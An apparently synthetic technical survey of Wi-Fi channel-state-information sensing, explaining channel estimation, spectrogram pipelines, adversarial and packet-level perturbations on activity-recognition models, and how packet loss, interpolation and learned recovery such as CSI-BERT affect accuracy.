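# Packet-level attacks on Wi-Fi sensing and the effect of privacy noise on them

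## How Wi-Fi packets become a reading of human activity

Wi-Fi sensing uses ordinary Wi-Fi signals to detect people and what they are doing, without a camera or any device on the body. A signal bounces off walls, furniture and people on its way from transmitter to receiver, so a person's movement changes the signal that arrives. A Wi-Fi receiver already measures these changes because it has to correct for them before it can decode any data. Sensing software feeds a copy of that measurement to a machine-learning model, which outputs a person's identity, breathing rate or activity, such as "walking". *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) dates the field to 2011, when the first public tool for copying the measurement out of a Wi-Fi card appeared.

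Channel state information (CSI) is the receiver's estimate, for each packet and each subcarrier, of how the radio channel changed the signal's amplitude and phase. *WiMANS: A Benchmark Dataset for WiFi-based Multi-user Activity Sensing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced WiMANS, a common public source of CSI recordings. Six volunteers, in groups of up to five, performed nine everyday activities in a classroom, a meeting room and an empty room while one desktop computer sent packets and another logged the CSI. The dataset contains 11,286 three-second recordings.

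### One packet, one subcarrier

Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequency bands called subcarriers and sends symbols on all of them at the same time. Cotti and colleagues give 64 subcarriers for a 20 MHz channel in Wi-Fi 4 and up to 2,048 for a 160 MHz channel in Wi-Fi 6. Reflections strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, so the receiver must correct each subcarrier separately.

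It gets these corrections from the preamble, the known sequence at the start of each packet. One part of the preamble, the long training field, exists largely for this purpose, as *FuseFi* (2025), a study of sensing with everyday traffic, explains. Take a single subcarrier. Let x be the training symbol that the transmitter sends, y the symbol that arrives, H the effect of the channel and n the noise:

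y = Hx + n

These are complex numbers, which hold an amplitude and a phase together. The receiver has y and, because the preamble is fixed in advance, it also has x. The least-squares estimate of H is the value h that makes |y − hx|² as small as possible. With one training symbol the smallest possible value is zero, and the estimate is a plain division:

Ĥ = y/x = H + n/x

So any noise on the training symbol passes directly into the CSI. *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020), a paper on identifying devices by their radio signals, writes the same division as multiplication by x*/|x|², where x* is the complex conjugate of x. The training symbols there have only two possible values. If we take these as +1 and −1, dividing by x either keeps the sign of y or flips it. For example, if the transmitter sends −1 and the receiver gets −0.6 − 0.3i, the estimate is 0.6 + 0.3i, which means that the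 channel has cut the amplitude on this subcarrier to about 0.67 and turned the phase by about 27 degrees.

Receivers usually have two long training symbols, as *A Software-Defined and Distributed Wi-Fi Channel-State Information Acquisition Testbed* (2024) describes. The least-squares estimate is then the average of the two quotients, which halves the noise power if the noise on the two symbols is independent. The receiver then divides the data symbols in the rest of the packet by Ĥ to recover what the transmitter sent. In this calculation the receiver assumes, without checking, that the transmitter sent x, so a device that alters its preamble also alters the CSI.

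In WiMANS, the transmitter and receiver have three antennas each, and the receiver estimates the channel for each of the nine antenna pairs. Both computers use an Intel 5300 network card. This card reports only 30 subcarriers, spread evenly over the 56 of a 20 MHz channel or the 114 of a 40 MHz channel, according to *OPERAnet* (2021), another dataset recorded with the same card. One packet therefore yields 3 × 3 × 30 = 270 complex numbers.

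### Why a moving body changes CSI

The signal reaches the receiver along many paths at once, and H is their sum. Some of the paths involve only walls and furniture and stay the same from packet to packet. Others touch a person, and their length changes as the person moves. With one moving path of strength a and length d(t), and everything static gathered into Hₛ,

H(t) = Hₛ + a·e^(−j2πd(t)/λ)

where λ is the wavelength. Each time the moving path grows or shrinks by one wavelength, its contribution turns through a full circle, alternately adding to the static part and cancelling some of it. If the static part has strength 1 and the moving path 0.2, the amplitude of H swings between 0.8 and 1.2.

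How fast the signal swings depends on the speed of the motion and the wavelength. WiMANS has recordings on channel 64 in the 5 GHz band (wavelength about 5.6 cm) and channel 12 in the 2.4 GHz band (about 12 cm). Someone who walks at 1 m/s directly away from both devices lengthens the reflected path by up to 2 m every second, which gives about 35 swings per second at 5 GHz and 16 at 2.4 GHz. *WiFi based Multi user Activity Recognition via User Conditioned Spatial Attention* (2026) uses only the 5 GHz recordings for this reason. Huang and colleagues also found higher accuracy at 5 GHz but attributed it to the 2.4 GHz band being more crowded and noisy, and both explanations may well be right.

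The phase of CSI should be more informative than the amplitude because it follows the path length directly, but it is hard to use in practice. The two devices' clocks are not synchronized, and *COST Action INTERACT WG2 Whitepaper* (Burr, Garcia Armada and colleagues, 2024) lists four hardware sources of unwanted phase shift, three of which vary over time. The common remedy is to discard the phase and keep the amplitude, which still carries the swings. However, the amplitude looks the same whether the moving path is growing or shrinking, and distance is lost. The alternative is to correct the phase, which gave higher accuracy than amplitude in one activity-recognition experiment in the whitepaper. WiMANS nevertheless comes with ready-made amplitude files, and Huang and colleagues ran their own benchmark on amplitude alone.

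### From packets to a spectrogram

One CSI estimate is a snapshot of the room, so activity shows only in a sequence of estimates. Each packet gives one estimate, which makes the packet rate the sampling rate. The receiver needs more than 2f evenly spaced samples per second to capture a swing in the CSI that repeats f times per second. WiMANS's transmitter sends 1,000 packets per second, enough to capture swings that repeat below 500 times per second, which is far more than walking produces. Cotti and colleagues use 150 packets per second, enough for swings below 75 per second.

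These rates come from laboratory transmitters that do little except send packets for sensing, whereas ordinary traffic comes in bursts. *FuseFi* starts from the irregular samples this produces, and *Cross-Domain Multi-Person Human Activity Recognition via Near-Field Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025) presents a dataset built from the normal traffic of smart devices, whose samples average 77 CSI entries. A WiMANS recording is designed to have 3,000, but some packets never arrive. Huang and colleagues report average losses of 4.52% at 2.4 GHz and 2.31% at 5 GHz, which leave about 2,864 and 2,931 snapshots.

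A model takes in a fixed-length run of snapshots, called a window. In WiMANS the window is the whole three-second recording, nominally an array of 3,000 × 3 × 3 × 30, or 810,000 amplitudes. Studies process this array in different ways before passing it to the model. Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues (2025) wanted to add noise under differential privacy, a formal limit on what released data can reveal about any one record. Their paper, *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing*, describes a fairly typical preprocessing chain for WiMANS.

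Preprocessing smooths the channel amplitude lightly over time to reduce jitter between packets. It then uses the packet timestamps to resample the stream by linear interpolation onto an even grid of fixed length. Suppose the amplitude is 0.90 at 11 ms and 0.96 at 14 ms, with the two packets in between missing. Interpolation fills in 0.92 and 0.94. These values are guesses based on a straight-line change in amplitude, and a downstream model cannot distinguish them from measurements.

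The next step is the short-time Fourier transform. It cuts the stream into short overlapping segments, tapers the ends of each one (Yilmaz and colleagues use the Hann window, a standard taper), and computes how much of each frequency the segment contains. The segments here are 256 samples long and start 64 samples apart. At 1,000 samples per second, each segment covers about a quarter of a second, and the frequencies come in steps of 3.9 Hz. A full WiMANS recording gives 43 segments. Their frequency contents, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, which shows how much of each frequency the CSI stream contains at each moment. The walker from the earlier example appears near 35 Hz, and her trace drops towards zero as she slows down. Breathing, at 0.1 to 0.7 Hz, falls well inside the lowest frequency step, so it appears only as a slow rise and fall from one segment to the next.

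In the last two steps, Yilmaz and colleagues take the logarithm of the magnitudes, so that strong frequencies do not mask weak ones, and rescale the values at each frequency using statistics from the training recordings. Other groups normalise earlier. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) rescale the raw amplitude of each subcarrier to even out differences in power between devices.

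Cotti and colleagues feed raw amplitudes to the model instead of a spectrogram. Bayik, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Recognition to Activity Counting*, treat a WiMANS recording as a picture. They lay out the 270 amplitudes of each packet as a row and stack the rows in time order. They then shrink the 3,000 rows to 270, so that each row combines about eleven packets and the picture fits a neural network first trained on photographs. Where packets are missing, they extend the end of the recording with a mirror image of its last part rather than interpolating by timestamp. The effect of a lost packet on the model's input therefore depends on the pipeline.

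### How well it works in 2026

The models do well in favourable conditions. Cotti and colleagues reached a median accuracy of 96.6% on twelve classes, one of them an empty room, with one person in one laboratory. Recognising the activities of several people at once is much harder. In the original WiMANS benchmark, the best models at 5 GHz identified the people present with 97.6 to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the room, but their activities with only 62 to 65%. Models using synchronised video reached up to 98.5% on activities.

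Bayik and colleagues point out that accuracy is also a generous measure for WiMANS when a model has to fill a slot for each possible user, because many slots are empty and a model can score well by answering "nobody" too often. They prefer macro-F1, which gives each class a score that combines false alarms and misses, then averages those scores. Their model reached a macro-F1 of 80.02% on people it had seen in training and 33.85% on people it had not. A change of person, room or receiver position is enough to make these systems unreliable, but an ordinary classifier keeps producing labels. Cotti and colleagues built a detector for such changes. It flagged 82.5% of the samples from changed conditions while rejecting 5.2% of the normal ones, though its performance varied considerably with the receiver's position.

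For most of the field's history, researchers could get CSI only from particular cards with modified drivers or firmware. IEEE 802.11bf, an amendment that adds support for sensing to the Wi-Fi standard, came out on September 26, 2025, according to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Wireless Local Area Networks* page. The official abstract from IEEE (2025) lists changes to the rules by which devices share the medium and to the interfaces of several radio types, including those of Wi-Fi 6 and Wi-Fi 7. The amendment covers licence-exempt bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz. Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, in *IEEE 802.11bf*, name presence detection and environment monitoring among the uses it should support. *CSI-Bench* offers more than 461 hours of CSI from commercial household devices in 26 indoor environments, with separate sets for fall detection and breathing monitoring.

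For many of these uses, a mistake is a nuisance, such as a lamp that stays off. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes point to two uses where mistakes are more serious. A fall detector for elderly people raises no alarm if it classifies a fall as sitting down. A system that unlocks a door or an account by gesture can let a stranger in if it classifies a gesture wrongly.

### When someone wants the wrong answer

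Errors of this kind can come from chance or from an attacker. Research on Wi-Fi sensing describes such attacks with terms from image recognition. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong answer. The attacker replaces the input x (here a whole window of CSI rather than a training symbol) with x + δ, keeps the size of δ below some limit, and looks for a δ that changes the label. For example, the attacker shifts the amplitudes in a window by a few per cent, in a pattern that changes the label from "lying down" to "sitting down". Random noise of the same size is not computed to change the label, and most of it moves the input in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

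Studies of CSI often express the limit on a perturbation's size as a signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the energy of the clean CSI divided by the energy of the perturbation, in decibels. A higher ratio means a weaker perturbation. At 20 dB, the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's energy and a tenth of its overall amplitude.

An attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it. For example, they might copy a fall detector's software from a device and calculate which change to the CSI most lowers its score for "fall". In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. They might train a substitute model on public recordings, work out a perturbation that fools the substitute, and try it on the real detector, hoping it works there too.

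Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system outputs any wrong label. A burglar, for example, may only need to avoid the label "walking". A targeted attack must produce a particular label, as when an intruder wants the system to recognise his gait as the owner's. Either kind may use a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern meant to work on most inputs, so the attacker does not have to compute a new one for every window.

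The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. If an attack on 200 windows of walking data makes the model misclassify 90 that it had classified correctly before, the rate is 45%. But if the model had already misclassified 20 of the 200, a study could instead divide by the remaining 180 and get 50%, or count the old errors as successes and get 55%. Success rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count in the same way.

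Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested white-box attacks on activity recognition in NTU-Fi, a laboratory dataset, and found average success rates of 3.0% at 40 dB, 34.5% at 20 dB and 64.8% at 5 dB. Black-box attacks using a substitute model had a success rate of 14.5% at 5 dB. White-box attacks succeeded less often against models that identify people, at 17.6% at 5 dB, and the paper concludes that vulnerability depends on the task. However, the results for the two tasks are not directly comparable, because only the attacks on identification were targeted, and targeted attacks are generally harder.

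All these perturbations were added to stored CSI, after the receiver had estimated it and before the model processed it. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes regard the results as an upper bound on what interference over the air could do, since a real transmitter cannot set every value of Ĥ at will. That is reasonable for perturbations of equal energy, but it does not cover an attacker who transmits with more power or affects which packets arrive.

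## What counts as a packet-level perturbation

Errors can enter CSI at four points before it reaches the model, and the equation y = Hx + n shows where. Errors are differences from the clean CSI, which is what the receiver would have estimated in the same room, at the scheduled moments, if nothing had disturbed the packets or the data.

Packets can get lost or arrive late, which leaves the receiver with no y for the scheduled moment. *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples* (2026) models a sensing session under 802.11bf as a series of evenly spaced opportunities, where each measurement depends on access to the channel and the arrival of a valid packet. The measurements that do take place remain correct. The estimate from a late packet is also correct, but it describes the channel at a later moment, so it misleads software that assumes the packet came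 on time.

The transmitter can alter its preamble. If it sends αx instead of x on some subcarrier, the receiver still divides by x and gets

Ĥ = αH + n/x

Here the packet arrives on schedule with a wrong estimate in it.

A separate transmitter can add interference over the air, as the attacker does in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024). If its signal z reaches the receiver through a channel G of its own during the preamble, then

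Ĥ = H + (Gz + n)/x

The attacker chooses z, but G depends on the room and on where the devices stand.

Finally, someone can change the channel estimate after the receiver has extracted it, replacing Ĥ with Ĥ + δ. Malware on the device that runs the model could do this, and researchers do it when they add noise to a stored dataset.

Lost or late packets, altered preambles and interference are packet-level perturbations in the strict sense, because they change which packets arrive, when they arrive or what CSI they yield. Changes made to the CSI after extraction don't count, because the packet has already yielded it. At that stage, malware can set each of the 270 values from a WiMANS packet separately. A transmitter that rescales the training symbols of its three antennas has less control, because it can choose only 90 factors and each one multiplies the CSI at all three receiving antennas.

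### Why papers blur the categories

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, altered preambles and did not deliberately drop packets. Their link lost 14.24% of its packets without the attack and 16.23% with it. Yilmaz and colleagues cite the attack as an example of "manipulation of traffic patterns". Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns*, define a traffic pattern as the packet rate and the intervals between packets, and by that definition the attack barely changed it. The misreading probably came from the words "packet perturbation" in the title of the 2024 paper.

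The same confusion affects experiments. Yilmaz and colleagues describe a stress test of "packet-level perturbations" that combines random 5% packet drop with small amplitude jitter. The drop is a fair imitation of packet loss, because deleting an entry from a recording leaves the same gap as a packet that never arrived. The jitter, however, changes the extracted amplitudes. The paper gives one score for both, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

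*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses ambiguous wording. It describes an attacker who adds "interference" to CSI "data", which could mean transmitting a radio signal or editing a file. Li and colleagues separate "digital" attacks, which modify received data, from "physical" ones, which act on the signal. This distinction is useful, but it groups a compromised router with a hostile second transmitter.

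A single attack can produce several kinds of perturbation. Strong interference can distort the CSI from one packet and destroy the next packet, and a badly distorted preamble can prevent the receiver from decoding the data that follows it. Researchers therefore have to report packet loss alongside any change in CSI values.

### Random and optimised changes

Any of these changes can be accidental or deliberate, and a deliberate change need not be optimised. Someone who blocks packets at random is attacking the system without computing anything about the model. An optimised attack would choose the packets whose loss is most likely to make the model predict a wrong label.

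Random packet loss and deliberate packet removal can have the same loss rate and very different effects. There are about 10²⁵⁷ ways to remove 150 of the 3,000 packets in a WiMANS recording. A test with random 5% loss samples a few of these and estimates the average effect, so it gives almost no information about which removal would do the most damage or how much damage it would do.

### Shifted features and wrong answers

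A model's features are the values it works from, such as the cells of a spectrogram or the numbers a neural network computes from them in an inner layer. A feature shift is a change in the distribution of these values caused by a perturbation. An error is a predicted label that differs from the true one. Either can occur without the other, so an experiment needs to measure both.

The simplest measures of feature shift are the changes in each feature's mean and variance over many windows, but they can miss a change in the shape of the feature's distribution. Suppose a feature equals −1 in half of the clean windows and 1 in the other half. After a perturbation, it equals 0 in three quarters of the windows, −2 in an eighth and 2 in an eighth. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both cases.

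Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects this change. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two sets of features are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2s²)

It equals 1 when a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the clean windows, and Y and Y′ from the perturbed ones. The squared discrepancy, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives it, is

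MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. With s = 1, the example gives 0.5677 + 0.6445 − 1.0642 = 0.1480. For a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if the distributions are identical.

Two batches of clean windows from real recordings will rarely give an MMD estimate of exactly zero. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes the standard test, which reports a difference only when the estimate exceeds a critical value. The result also depends on the kernel width s, which is commonly set to the median distance between observations. MMD values from two studies are comparable only if the features, kernel and width match.

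MMD can also miss a change completely when computed on all activities pooled together. For example, a perturbation could swap the features of walking and sitting windows. If the two activities are equally common, the pooled distribution stays the same and the MMD is zero, but a previously perfect model gets every window wrong. Computing the MMD separately for each activity reveals the swap.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes instead use MMD as a penalty in their constrained attacks, to keep the perturbed CSI close to the distribution of clean CSI. A small MMD in these attacks reflects the restriction on the attacker and is not evidence that the perturbation is harmless.

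A small shift in a model's features can cause an error even when a much larger shift does not. Let u be the strength of fast swings in the CSI and v the strength of slow ones, and suppose the model outputs "walking" if u exceeds v and "sitting" otherwise. A window of walking has u = 5 and v = 4. Doubling every amplitude moves it to (10, 8), a distance of 6.4, and the output is still "walking". Moving it to (4.4, 4.6), a distance of only 0.85, changes the output to "sitting".

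The outcome depends on the direction of the change. The boundary u = v lies 0.71 from the original point, and a push of length 0.85 in a random direction crosses it about 19% of the time. Random noise is much less likely to cross a boundary when there are more dimensions. A WiMANS window has 810,000 amplitudes, so the component of random noise along any fixed direction is typically 1/√810,000, or 1/900, of the noise's total length. An optimised perturbation can put its whole length towards the boundary. Real models have curved boundaries, so these figures are only a guide, but they explain why a model can withstand strong random noise and still fail under a much weaker attack.

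### Four hard cases

A person who steps between the two devices blocks the direct path, so the signal reaches the receiver by bending around the body or reflecting off the room. The features may shift a great deal, and the model may well make a mistake. Still, this is not a packet-level perturbation, because H itself has changed and Ĥ correctly reflects the change, which is the effect sensing depends on. Blocking the path counts as a packet-level perturbation only if the body weakens the signal so much that packets fail to arrive.

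A busy network produces packet-level perturbations even without an attacker. Wi-Fi devices listen before they transmit and wait a random time if the channel is occupied, so even a transmitter with a fixed schedule sends at uneven intervals. *Multi-Station WiFi CSI Sensing Framework Robust to Station-wise Feature Missingness* (2026) notes that access points also cause uneven timing when their operating systems cannot guarantee that a task runs on time.

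The number of missing packets is hard to determine. For a transmitter that should send f packets per second, *LoFi* (2024) estimates the number lost between two arrivals as the gap in seconds times f, minus one, rounded and never below zero. At 100 packets per second, a 40 ms gap gives an estimate of three lost packets. But a packet that arrives 10 ms late leaves a 20 ms gap before it, which the formula counts as one lost packet even though none was lost.

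Ordinary traffic has no sensing schedule against which to count lost packets. In two-minute recordings by Yin and colleagues, video streaming averaged 67.1 packets per second but ranged from 1 to 352, web browsing averaged 26.8, and an idle connection averaged 10. Despite its low rate, the idle connection may have delivered every packet. *FuseFi* instead uses two measures that depend only on when packets arrive. The missing rate is the share of fixed time slots with no packet. The sampling coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the intervals between packets divided by their mean, and is 0 for perfectly even arrivals. With 100 slots per second, the paper's recordings of everyday traffic have missing rates of 56 to 60% and coefficients of 1.68 to 1.83. Three public datasets with packets sent specially for sensing have missing rates of 9 to 15% and coefficients of 0.28 to 0.33.

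Jamming can count as packet loss or delay, or as interference in the CSI, depending on what happens to each packet. It causes loss when it destroys the packet, and delay when it keeps the channel busy so that the transmitter waits. It causes CSI interference when the packet survives with a distorted preamble. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) treats the preamble as the natural target for an attack on channel estimation.

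The last case is a router that rescales its preamble. This is packet-level by definition, but its effect depends on whether the router scales every subcarrier by the same factor. *FuseFi* divides each packet's amplitudes by the square root of the sum of their squares, so amplitudes of 3 and 4 on two subcarriers are divided by 5 and become 0.6 and 0.8. If the router doubles both, the receiver measures 6 and 8, and the division again gives 0.6 and 0.8. If it doubles only the first, the receiver measures 6 and 4, the division gives 0.83 and 0.55, and the change reaches the model.

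Uniform rescaling also happens in normal operation, because transmitters adjust their power and receivers adjust their amplification from packet to packet. *FuseFi* includes the division for this reason. Deliberate changes to individual subcarriers can be benign too. *Privacy Protection in WiFi Sensing via CSI Fuzzing* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes altering the training symbols to stop others from sensing, so an altered preamble alone does not prove an attack.

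### Converting perturbation sizes

Studies of altered CSI values report the size of the change in several ways. Let r be the norm ratio ‖δ‖/‖x‖, where x is the clean CSI, δ is the perturbation, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. The signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels is −20 log₁₀ r.

Papers define PSR, the perturbation-to-signal ratio, differently. Li and colleagues use it for r and set a limit of 0.05. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use it for the energy ratio in decibels, which is negative when the perturbation is weaker than the signal.

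| Norm ratio r (PSR in Li and colleagues) | Energy ratio r² | Signal-to-perturbation ratio | PSR in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 40 dB | −40 dB |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 26 dB | −26 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 dB | −20 dB |
| 0.316 | 0.1 | 10 dB | −10 dB |
| 0.562 | 0.316 | 5 dB | −5 dB |
| 1 | 1 | 0 dB | 0 dB |

Multiplying x by α is the same as adding (α − 1)x, so a multiplicative change can also be expressed as r. Multiplying every subcarrier by 1.1 gives r = 0.1, or 20 dB, and multiplying by 0.5 gives r = 0.5, or about 6 dB.

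Perturbations with the same ratio can still be spread differently across subcarriers. With 52 subcarriers of equal amplitude, r = 0.05 permits a 5% change on all of them or a 36% change on a single one. The limit also depends on the choice of x. Li and colleagues divide by the average magnitude of the legitimate transmitter's signal, whereas Gopalakrishnan and Hailes scale the limit to each sample, so a weak sample has a smaller limit.

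The largest discrepancy can come from the static part of the channel. In the earlier example of a moving reflection, the amplitude swings between 0.8 and 1.2, so a perturbation of 0.05 is 26 dB below the whole signal. If a study subtracts the mean amplitude before it measures x, only the swing remains, and the same perturbation is about 9 dB below it.

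## How lost packets change features and predictions

Packet loss removes entries from the CSI series and leaves the rest correct. Take the CSI amplitude on one subcarrier as a series c[t], with one value for each scheduled packet t. Let the mask m[t] be 1 if packet t arrives and 0 if it does not. If the software writes a zero wherever a value is missing, the model receives

z[t] = m[t]·c[t]

Multiplying two series in time convolves their spectra. With N scheduled packets and capital letters for the Fourier transforms,

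Z[k] = (1/N) Σ M[q]·C[k − q], summed over q from 0 to N − 1

So each frequency k in the result contains energy from every frequency in the CSI, weighted by the mask's spectrum. A mask of all ones has energy only at q = 0, so it changes nothing. Lost packets give the mask energy at other values of q, which moves part of a swing's energy to frequencies where the person produced none.

Suppose each packet goes missing independently with probability p. The mask, which is 1 for a received packet and 0 for a lost one, then equals a constant, 1 − p, plus random noise with variance p(1 − p). At 5% loss, a signal oscillating at a single frequency keeps on average 90.25% of its energy at that frequency. Another 4.75% spreads evenly over the whole spectrum, and the remaining 5% disappears with the lost packets.

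The static part of the channel spreads in the same way, and it is usually much stronger than the swing. In the earlier example of a moving reflection, the static level of 1 has an energy of 1, while the swing of 0.2 either way has an energy of only 0.02. In a spectrogram segment of 256 samples, zero-filling 5% of the packets leaves the peak of the swing about 17 dB above the floor of spread energy (ignoring the taper). If the software subtracts the mean before it writes in the zeros, the peak is 34 dB above the floor. Taking the logarithm of the magnitudes makes such a floor more prominent in the model's input, because a little added energy can raise an almost empty cell by many decibels.

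If every twentieth packet is missing at 1,000 packets per second, the loss rate is still 5%, but the regular spacing puts the mask's energy at multiples of 50 Hz. A walker's 35 Hz trace gains copies at frequencies including 15, 65 and 85 Hz, each with about a twentieth of the trace's amplitude. If the static part is still in the data, it produces a false line at 50 Hz about half as strong as the real trace.

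### What interpolation gets wrong

Linear interpolation avoids the trouble with the static part, since a straight line between two equal values is exact. Its error comes from the swing. Let the missing value be cos θ, and let φ = 2πf/fₛ be the angle through which a swing of frequency f turns between packets at a rate of fₛ per second. The two neighbours are cos(θ − φ) and cos(θ + φ), and their average is

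½[cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ)] = cos θ · cos φ

The estimate is therefore the true value multiplied by cos φ, and the relative error is 1 − cos(2πf/fₛ), regardless of where in the swing the packet is lost. This error is about 7% for a 60 Hz component at 1,000 packets per second and about 69% for a 10 Hz component at 50 packets per second. If 5% of the packets are lost, with no two in a row, the ratio of the error's energy to the swing's energy is 0.05 times the square of the relative error.

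| Swing and packet rate | Relative error of one filled value | Error energy at 5% isolated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35 Hz at 1,000 per second | 2.4% | 45 dB below the swing |
| 60 Hz at 1,000 per second | 7.0% | 36 dB below |
| 16 Hz at 100 per second | 46% | 20 dB below |
| 10 Hz at 50 per second | 69% | 16 dB below |
| 35 Hz at 100 per second | 159% | 9 dB below |
| Zero-filling after subtracting the mean, any frequency | 100% | 13 dB below |

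Interpolation is worse than filling the gap with the mean once f exceeds a quarter of the packet rate, because cos φ is then negative and the filled value has the wrong sign. That limit is 250 Hz for WiMANS, well above the frequencies a walking person produces, but only 25 Hz for a link that sends 100 packets per second. The same loss rate can therefore be harmless in one dataset and serious in another. The random 5% packet drop that Yilmaz and colleagues applied to WiMANS is a mild case.

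### Why a burst does more harm

The table assumes that the packets immediately before and after a lost packet both arrived. With independent 5% loss, this holds for about 90% of lost packets. Real links often lose several packets in a row, and interpolation then has to fill a longer gap.

When a three-second WiMANS recording loses 150 of its 3,000 packets, the interpolation error depends on whether the losses are consecutive. If they are isolated, interpolating a 35 Hz oscillation leaves an error 45 dB below the oscillation. If they are consecutive, the packets on either side of the gap are 151 ms apart, and interpolation replaces more than five full cycles with a straight line. Averaged over where in the cycle the gap begins, the error has about 1.6 times the energy of the missing stretch. Over the whole recording, that error is 11 dB below the oscillation and has about 2,700 times the energy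 of the error from isolated losses.

The burst also concentrates the error in time. Scattered losses remove about 13 samples from each 256-sample segment of the spectrogram, while the burst affects only six or seven of the 43 segments. In a segment centred on the gap, about 89% of the Hann taper's weight falls on the missing samples, so the walker's trace drops to roughly a tenth of its normal amplitude. A short pause in the walk would look much the same. A burst could therefore plausibly cause wrong labels, especially for a brief event such as a fall, which may lie mostly inside the gap.

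Scattered 5% loss leaves 950 samples per second, far more than needed to capture a walker's movement. A burst leaves no samples while it lasts, so better interpolation between the packets on either side cannot recover the missing signal. Anything that fills the gap has to come from knowledge of how such signals usually behave.

### Learned recovery

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the Missing Data*, tried to learn that knowledge from the recordings themselves. Their model, CSI-BERT, adapts BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. Training replaces between 15% and 70% of the received packets with random values, and the model learns to restore the originals from the other packets and their timestamps. A second network is trained to distinguish restored CSI from real CSI, which pushes the first towards realistic output. The method needs no complete recordings,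 so it can train on the same lossy data that it later repairs.

The data came from a home router and an ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller with Wi-Fi, placed 1.5 metres apart in a cluttered conference room. Eight volunteers made six gestures while the devices exchanged 100 packets per second at 2.4 GHz. On average 14.51% of the packets were missing, and the loss in a single second ranged from 1% to 70%.

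To measure recovery directly, the researchers deleted a further 15% of the packets at random and compared the restored values with the true ones. CSI-BERT's average error was 9.5% of the true value, compared with 13.4% for linear interpolation. These percentages are relative to the whole amplitude, including its static part, so they are not comparable with the relative errors in the table above. The researchers credit CSI-BERT with using relationships among subcarriers, which interpolation ignores. Those relationships can help only indirectly, because a lost packet removes the values for all 52 subcarriers.

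The paper also reports that recovering lost data raised the accuracy of other sensing models by an average of about 15 percentage points compared with leaving the gaps unfilled. The average covers five models and two tasks, identifying the gesture and identifying the person. Linear interpolation gains about 10 points in the same comparison, so the learned method, CSI-BERT, adds about 5 more. Results vary widely between models. On gestures, the accuracy of a ResNet, a type of network first developed for images, rose from 70.3% on unfilled data to 80.8% with linear interpolation and 92.6% with CSI-BERT filling only the gaps.

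CSI-BERT can also replace the entire series, including the packets that arrived, with its own output. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 points across the same models and tasks, compared with 13 points from filling only the gaps. Some of the benefit may come from smoothing noise in the packets that arrived.

The sequel, *CSI-BERT2* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2024), tested eight models on five tasks, again at 100 packets per second. Average accuracy across models and tasks was 68.1% with the gaps unfilled, 75.2% with linear interpolation and 78.4% when CSI-BERT2 filled them. But CSI-BERT2 used as a classifier on unfilled data had the highest score in every task, tying in one, which complicates the case for recovery. The classifier marks each gap with a placeholder and uses the timestamps, and its training hides additional packets to expose it to many different loss rates.

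Filling the gaps left by lost packets lowered this classifier's accuracy in four of the five tasks. In recognising actions such as walking and falling, its accuracy fell from 88.6% on unfilled data to 72.2% when it first filled the gaps itself, and to 74.2% with linear interpolation. This is probably because the filled data no longer show which values are estimates. Losing that information hurts a model that can use it, but should have little effect on one that needs complete, evenly spaced input.

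The same paper tested models trained at 100 packets per second on data at 50, which amounts to losing every second packet. CSI-BERT2's accuracy in recognising gestures fell from 99.5% to 97.8%. The other models received linearly interpolated data, and the effect depended heavily on the architecture, so the loss rate alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a system will lose. A small convolutional network fell from 58.4% to 20.4%, close to chance for six gestures, while a simple multilayer network fell from 72.9% to 69.8%. Some models identified people slightly better at the lower rate.

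### Models that work with the gaps

*FuseFi* also leaves the gaps unfilled. Its network applies attention to the packets using their arrival times and converts any number of them into a fixed-length summary. It recognised six activities with 96.9% accuracy on CSI from everyday traffic in two frequency bands. Adding linear interpolation, the usual repair, again lowered accuracy, to 92.3%.

The paper's most useful experiment separates the effect of the amount of loss from the effect of its timing. The researchers removed packets from a steady stream of 100 per second, varying the missing rate from 0 to 90% and the sampling coefficient of variation (the measure of uneven timing introduced earlier) from 0 to 3. Up to a missing rate of 50%, accuracy stayed between 84.9% and 86.8% at every level of unevenness. At a missing rate of 90%, accuracy was still 85.2% with regular timing but fell to 73.7%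 with a coefficient of 3.

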